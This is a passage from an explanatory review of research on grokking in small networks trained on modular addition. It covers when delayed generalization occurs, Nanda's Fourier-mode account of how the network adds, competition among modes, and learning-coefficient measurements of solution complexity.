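Here P is the number of weights and f is the fraction of the network's capacity that memorizing the training set would use. For p = 113, the formulas give a generalization time of about 125 epochs and a memorization time of about 210 for a network with 200,000 weights. With a million weights, generalization takes about 21 epochs and memorization about 7, so memorization comes first. In extremely large networks the order reverses again, because memorization time levels off near three epochs while generalization time keeps falling.

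A delay should therefore occur only between two network sizes. As p rises, the training set grows and takes longer to memorize, so this range narrows. The formulas predict that the range vanishes near p = 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. For larger p, no network size should produce late generalization in every run.

Song and Ye then trained networks on larger primes. They found five exceptions beyond 168, at p = 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199 among the sizes they tried. At p = 199, 30 of 190 runs still generalized late, but no size did so in all ten seeds. The prediction was roughly right about where consistent delays end, and the exceptions fall within its uncertainty.

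In their smaller experiments, Song and Ye could locate both the crossing point and the start of the delay in only 6 of 25 combinations of prime and learning rate, so these experiments provide little evidence about the learning rate. They provide more evidence about weight decay. With weight decay set to zero, Song and Ye could locate both points for two of six primes, which means that at some network size all five seeds generalized after memorizing. Dropout still provided some regularization in these networks.

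### Stuck or slow

Vaintrob and Hänni left open whether a network that stays at a memorizing solution is permanently stuck or only moving very slowly. Some evidence comes from networks that Varma and colleagues trained near the critical dataset size. Ungrokking networks, which started from the rule, kept a test accuracy of about 70% with only 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000. When both kinds trained on the same small sets, the ungrokking networks also ended with a lower training loss, so the networks trained from scratch had missed a better solution. But it is hard to tell whether a network has stopped permanently, since the network that paused for 10 million passes later generalized.

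In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how far the weights moved as they trained one-layer transformers to compute x² + y modulo 67, averaging over 20 runs. The distance the weights travelled in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to about 0.01 during the first 100 epochs, and kept falling. After memorization the weights followed an almost straight path, and copies of a network with slightly different weights stayed close together. With weight decay, the networks still generalized after about 3,000 epochs, so they were not permanently stuck. Their slow, steady drift resembles the slow phase in the proofs by Musat and by Boursier and colleagues.

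Chan and colleagues then tried to shorten the wait. Whenever the path became nearly straight, they swapped the values of randomly chosen pairs of weights within a layer, and undid the swap if it raised the training loss above its initial level. These networks generalized after about 650 epochs without weight decay. Adding large random noise to the weights produced a similar speedup. This supports Vaintrob's view that disturbance can help a network leave a memorizing solution, even without weight decay. But swapping weights at random disturbs a network much more than an ordinary training step does, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger learning rate would help.

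## What is seen inside trained networks, and how Nanda's account compares

Test accuracy can stay flat for thousands of steps while the weights keep changing, so researchers have to examine the weights to find out what a network learns in that time. Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, did this for a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Nanda and Lieberum first described the results in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), and Nanda and colleagues refined that account in a 2023 paper.

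### How the network adds

The network turns addition into rotation. Suppose the numbers 0 to 112 sit evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Adding b to a then means turning from a's position by b's angle, and completing a full turn removes 113. The numbers can also be arranged so that each sits k places on from the last. Each k from 1 to 56 gives a different circle, and these circles are the Fourier modes.

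For a mode with frequency w = 2πk/113, the computation has three steps:

1. The network looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in its embedding, a table of learned values for each input number.
2. It multiplies these values in pairs and combines the products to get cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and gets sin(w(a+b)) in a similar way.
3. It gives each possible answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

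A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here that happens only when a+b−c is a multiple of 113, so for 60 + 70 the highest logit is the one for 17.

A single mode barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones, because the two nearest wrong answers are 1/113 of a turn away and their cosines are just 0.0015 lower. Nanda's network used five modes, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their logits. This widens the gap because numbers close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. If all five modes had equal strength, the right answer, 17, would score 5 and the best wrong answers, 1 and 33, would score about 2.6.

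The evidence that the network works this way is strong. Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits, and that 433 of the network's 512 neurons each mostly follow a single mode. When they deleted everything in the logits except the five modes, the loss fell by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each mode) that carry the modes from the neurons to the logits, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm using other modes.

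### The rule grows before test accuracy moves

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the five modes, they could track the rule and the memorized answers separately. Restricted loss, the loss when only the five modes are kept in the logits, shows how well the rule would do alone. Excluded loss, the loss on the training examples when the five modes are removed, shows how well the network would do without the rule. They used the two measures to divide training into three phases.

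| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Total squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | rises |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | flat | falls |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly | falls sharply |

During circuit formation, the network increasingly used the rule to answer sums it had already memorized. A few modes already stood out in the embedding after 7,000 passes, about 2,000 passes before test performance began to improve.

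Nanda's network made steady progress towards the rule for 8,000 passes. This counts against Millidge's 2022 suggestion that training moves at random among solutions that fit the data until it finds one that generalizes, because a pure random walk would not progress so steadily. Nanda's training also used the whole training set at every step, so apart from rounding error, nothing in it was random after the starting weights were chosen.

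Test accuracy rose suddenly during cleanup, when the rule was already well developed. Memorizing circuits add more or less arbitrary amounts to the logits of unseen sums, and the rule has to outweigh them. A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows how sharply accuracy can rise as these amounts shrink. Suppose the rule raises the right answer's logit by 2, and memorization adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the 113 logits. The right answer then has the highest logit about 31% of the time. Halving the noise raises this to about 91%.

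Part of the suddenness of grokking may come from the removal of memorizing circuits, whereas Vaintrob attributes it to the growth of the generalizing circuit. It is less clear how suddenly that circuit grew. The 2022 post describes a rapid change between about 8,000 and 12,000 passes, using a measure close to restricted loss. The 2023 paper stresses gradual growth, although its restricted loss curve also bends around the time test loss drops.

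Both measures depend on knowing the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues chose the five modes by looking at the finished network. They got similar curves by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 modes and taking the largest, but this still requires knowing that the network uses Fourier modes. They also could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

### Nanda's explanation

Nanda's explanation starts from circuits whose parts are useful only together. His main example is the induction circuit, which language models use to continue repeated sequences. One part records the word before each word, and another uses that record to find what followed the current word last time. Neither part lowers the loss without the other, so the gradient on each is weak at first. Once both begin to form, each makes the other more useful, so their growth accelerates.

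Nanda assumed that memorization needs no such coordination, so the network memorizes first. Weight decay favours the rule once the training set exceeds the critical size that Varma and colleagues later studied, so delayed generalization should appear just above that size.

Nanda and Lieberum tested this on other tasks that small transformers learn abruptly even when data is plentiful. One was adding five-digit numbers, which has about 10 billion possible sums. Trained with weight decay on only 700 examples, the network memorized them and generalized later. Nanda found the number 700 by trial and error, so the experiment shows that weight decay and limited data can produce delayed generalization, but not that the theory can predict how much data to use. With unlimited data, the loss on each of the answer's six digits had its own sudden drop.

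In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo asked why training would strengthen a half-formed rule, since extra weight incurs a penalty and weakening the memorized answers to compensate should raise the loss. Vaintrob's sketch of how a network might get stuck relies on the same obstacle. Nanda replied that the network did seem to weaken its memorization while building the rule, which surprised him, but that he hadn't looked into it closely enough to be confident.

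### Where Nanda and the dialogue differ

Vaintrob and Hänni agree with the two main parts of this explanation, that generalizing circuits start slowly and that they are more efficient once complete. Vaintrob credited the efficiency idea to Nanda's paper, or possibly to the original report by Power and colleagues.

The disagreement over weight decay and scarce data is partly about terms. Vaintrob uses "grokking" for what Nanda calls a "phase change", and Nanda treats weight decay and limited data as contributing only to the delay in generalization. They still differ on whether that delay requires regularization, as it did in Nanda's networks but not in the experiments Vaintrob cited.

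The learning rate has no role in Nanda's explanation or in Hänni's. Vaintrob suspected that the "reasonably high" learning rate mattered even in Nanda's experiments, though batch noise cannot be the reason there.

Nanda and Vaintrob also disagreed about which question was hard. Nanda wrote that he had reduced his confusion about grokking to "my confusion about phase changes", which left Question B, why grokking is sudden, largely open. He thought Question A, why it comes late, had a fairly simple answer, since memorization is easier to reach and the rule is only slightly preferable. Vaintrob began with the opposite view, but he had difficulty completing his own argument about B, which suggests that Nanda was right to leave it open.

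Nanda later argued that people overrate these results, particularly as a guide to how language models learn. In a review of the 2022 post, he called grokking "a fragile and transitionary state" that requires well-chosen settings and a lot of training on the same data. He thought it gave some hint that larger models learn individual circuits suddenly, but he wanted much more evidence from real models. He also warned that his techniques were specific to modular addition and that even a one-layer language model is much harder to interpret.

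Inspecting one small network this thoroughly is enough to refute a general claim, such as that nothing useful changes while test accuracy is flat, but it is much weaker support for a general theory. Modular addition has a compact solution that known mathematics describes exactly, and a single kind of circuit solves the whole task, but most tasks probably have neither property.

### Whether circuits are present from the start

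Nanda leaned towards one of the two accounts of warm-up that Hänni had put to Vaintrob, in which the circuit is present in rudimentary form from the beginning. His favourite evidence was a video by Eric Michaud, which showed an untrained network's embedding along the two directions in which the embedding forms a circle after training. The numbers already formed a rough circle. Nanda conceded that this evidence was fairly weak, because it is hard to tell a circuit that exists at the start from one that training finds in the first 200 steps.

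A wide enough network is bound to contain some version of every circuit. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, point out that if the embedding has at least as many values per number as there are numbers, a random embedding contains a perfect circle for every mode, visible under the right linear projection. Nanda's network had 128 values for each of 113 numbers, so it started with all 56 circles. This doesn't explain why only a few of them grow.

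Modes that start out stronger are much more likely to survive training. Ding and colleagues took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the training examples. A mode's initial strength had a correlation of 0.85 with how often it survived. When they strengthened one mode well beyond the others before training, it survived almost every time. The starting embedding did not fully determine which modes survived, however. When all but two modes started near zero, the stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes revived some of the others.

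He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how modes compete inside a single neuron. They analyze a two-layer network that squares each neuron's input. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every mode. For each mode, the input and output weights form waves with horizontal shifts φ and ψ, respectively. Squaring doubles the input shift, so the two layers work together best when ψ = 2φ. A mode's growth rate depends on cos(2φ − ψ) and on its current size, and training gradually aligns the shifts. He and colleagues prove that the mode with the largest starting size and the best alignment outgrows the rest and dominates the neuron.

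This supplies the structure that the two-weight illustration assumed. The squared neuron multiplies its input weights together and then by an output weight, so its contribution is a product of three small factors and grows slowly at first, for the same reason as the three-weight circuit. The proof also supports the view that the circuit is present from the beginning. But it assumes small starting weights and training on the whole table, which leaves no unseen sums on which generalization could be delayed.

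He and colleagues also trained a network with p = 23 on 75% of the table, with a weight decay of 2, and it generalized late. While it memorized, every mode in a neuron kept growing, at different speeds. Weight decay then removed the losing modes, and test loss fell sharply. The network memorized by using a rough, cluttered version of the rule in the same neurons, which fits poorly with the idea of two separate sets of circuits. The delay was also less dramatic than in Nanda's network. He and colleagues' network adds its two inputs, so learning 17 + 9 also teaches it 9 + 17, and about 72% of the test sums would have had their reversed version in the training set.

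Neither study fully explains why training should favour Fourier modes. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find these waves just because a network can represent addition with them, and tries to derive the preference from the training data.

### How many modes, and in what order

Vaintrob and Rimsky looked at the same competition in their own networks. Vaintrob plotted the loss for each mode in the dialogue's example network, which learned five modes but had room for twelve. Early on, the modes split into those that kept improving and those whose loss settled at a useless baseline.

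Comparing the other experiments gives some support to Vaintrob's suggestion that regularization limits the number of modes. Nanda's network, with a weight decay of 1, kept 5 of 56 modes, and Ding and colleagues' networks, with a weight decay of 0.5, kept between 3 and 5. When He and colleagues trained on the full table without weight decay, their network kept all 11 of its available modes, with different neurons using different modes. The comparison is loose, because the networks also differed in design and in p. Ding and colleagues also found that more modes survived when the embedding was larger.

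In *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023), Vaintrob and Rimsky proposed that training is a greedy search that repeatedly finds whichever small circuit most easily reduces the loss. Guessing 10 weights correctly twice is far easier than guessing 20 at once, so training should produce several small circuits rather than one large one, even if the large one is simpler overall.

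Vaintrob and Rimsky tested a related prediction with images that combined a handwritten digit and a pattern, either of which was enough to identify the label. The network had to memorize the patterns but could recognize the digits by their shapes. They made the two tasks about equally complex, and the network learned both at similar rates. This supports Vaintrob's view that networks memorize first only because memorizing circuits are small.

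Modular addition fitted the greedy picture less well. The circuits formed one after another, but often two or three appeared at once or very close together. If training found circuits one at a time by chance, their arrival times would follow a Poisson process, and such clusters would be unlikely. Vaintrob and Rimsky had not analyzed the timing statistically and did not explain the clusters.

The later work suggests two possible reasons. If all the modes grow in parallel from the start, as in He and colleagues' analysis, those with similar starting strengths should mature at similar times. Modes may also make each other more useful. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one mode from a trained network, it could not do the task. With two modes its loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. Nobody has tested either explanation against the clusters Vaintrob and Rimsky saw.

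### Measuring complexity

At a hackathon in October 2023, Vaintrob and Rimsky also measured how complex the learned solutions were, using the learning coefficient. This number, usually written λ, measures how hard it is to reach a low loss by choosing weights at random. The share of weight settings whose loss is within a small distance ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If λ is 10, halving ε makes such settings about a thousand times rarer. In the simplest case, λ is half the number of weights that have to be right.

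In networks that generalized, the estimates grew in proportion to p and came within a factor of two of the theoretical value. To measure pure memorization, they trained networks on random tables that follow no rule. For these networks, the coefficient grew roughly in proportion to p², as the number of entries does. For tables up to p = 25, it matched the number of memorized entries almost exactly, apart from a constant offset. The fit worsened for larger tables, where the networks had trouble memorizing everything. This supports the other assumption behind Vaintrob's 2025 model, that each memorized sum adds about 1 to the coefficient.

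For the largest prime Vaintrob and Rimsky tried, different runs learned between 4 and 7 circuits, but the networks' coefficients differed by only about 10%. If the complexity of each circuit simply added up, the largest solution would have been nearly twice as complex as the smallest. They suggested that getting one circuit or a small group right is almost enough for a low loss, so the coefficient reflects the complexity of that group, regardless of how many other circuits there are. They acknowledged that this is a simplification, because several circuits together do much better than their separate performance would suggest.

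The coefficient can be estimated from the training examples alone, without knowing the algorithm, which would make it more widely useful than restricted or excluded loss. Vaintrob and Rimsky reported that it also reflected the change from memorization to generalization during training. A commenter doubted this, because test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, with no corresponding point that the commenter could see in the coefficient's curve. The commenter suggested that the coefficient's rise might simply track the fall in training loss. The theory also gives less support to estimates made during training, because it applies to networks that have reached a minimum. Vaintrob and Rimsky described these estimates as ad hoc and sensitive to the settings used.
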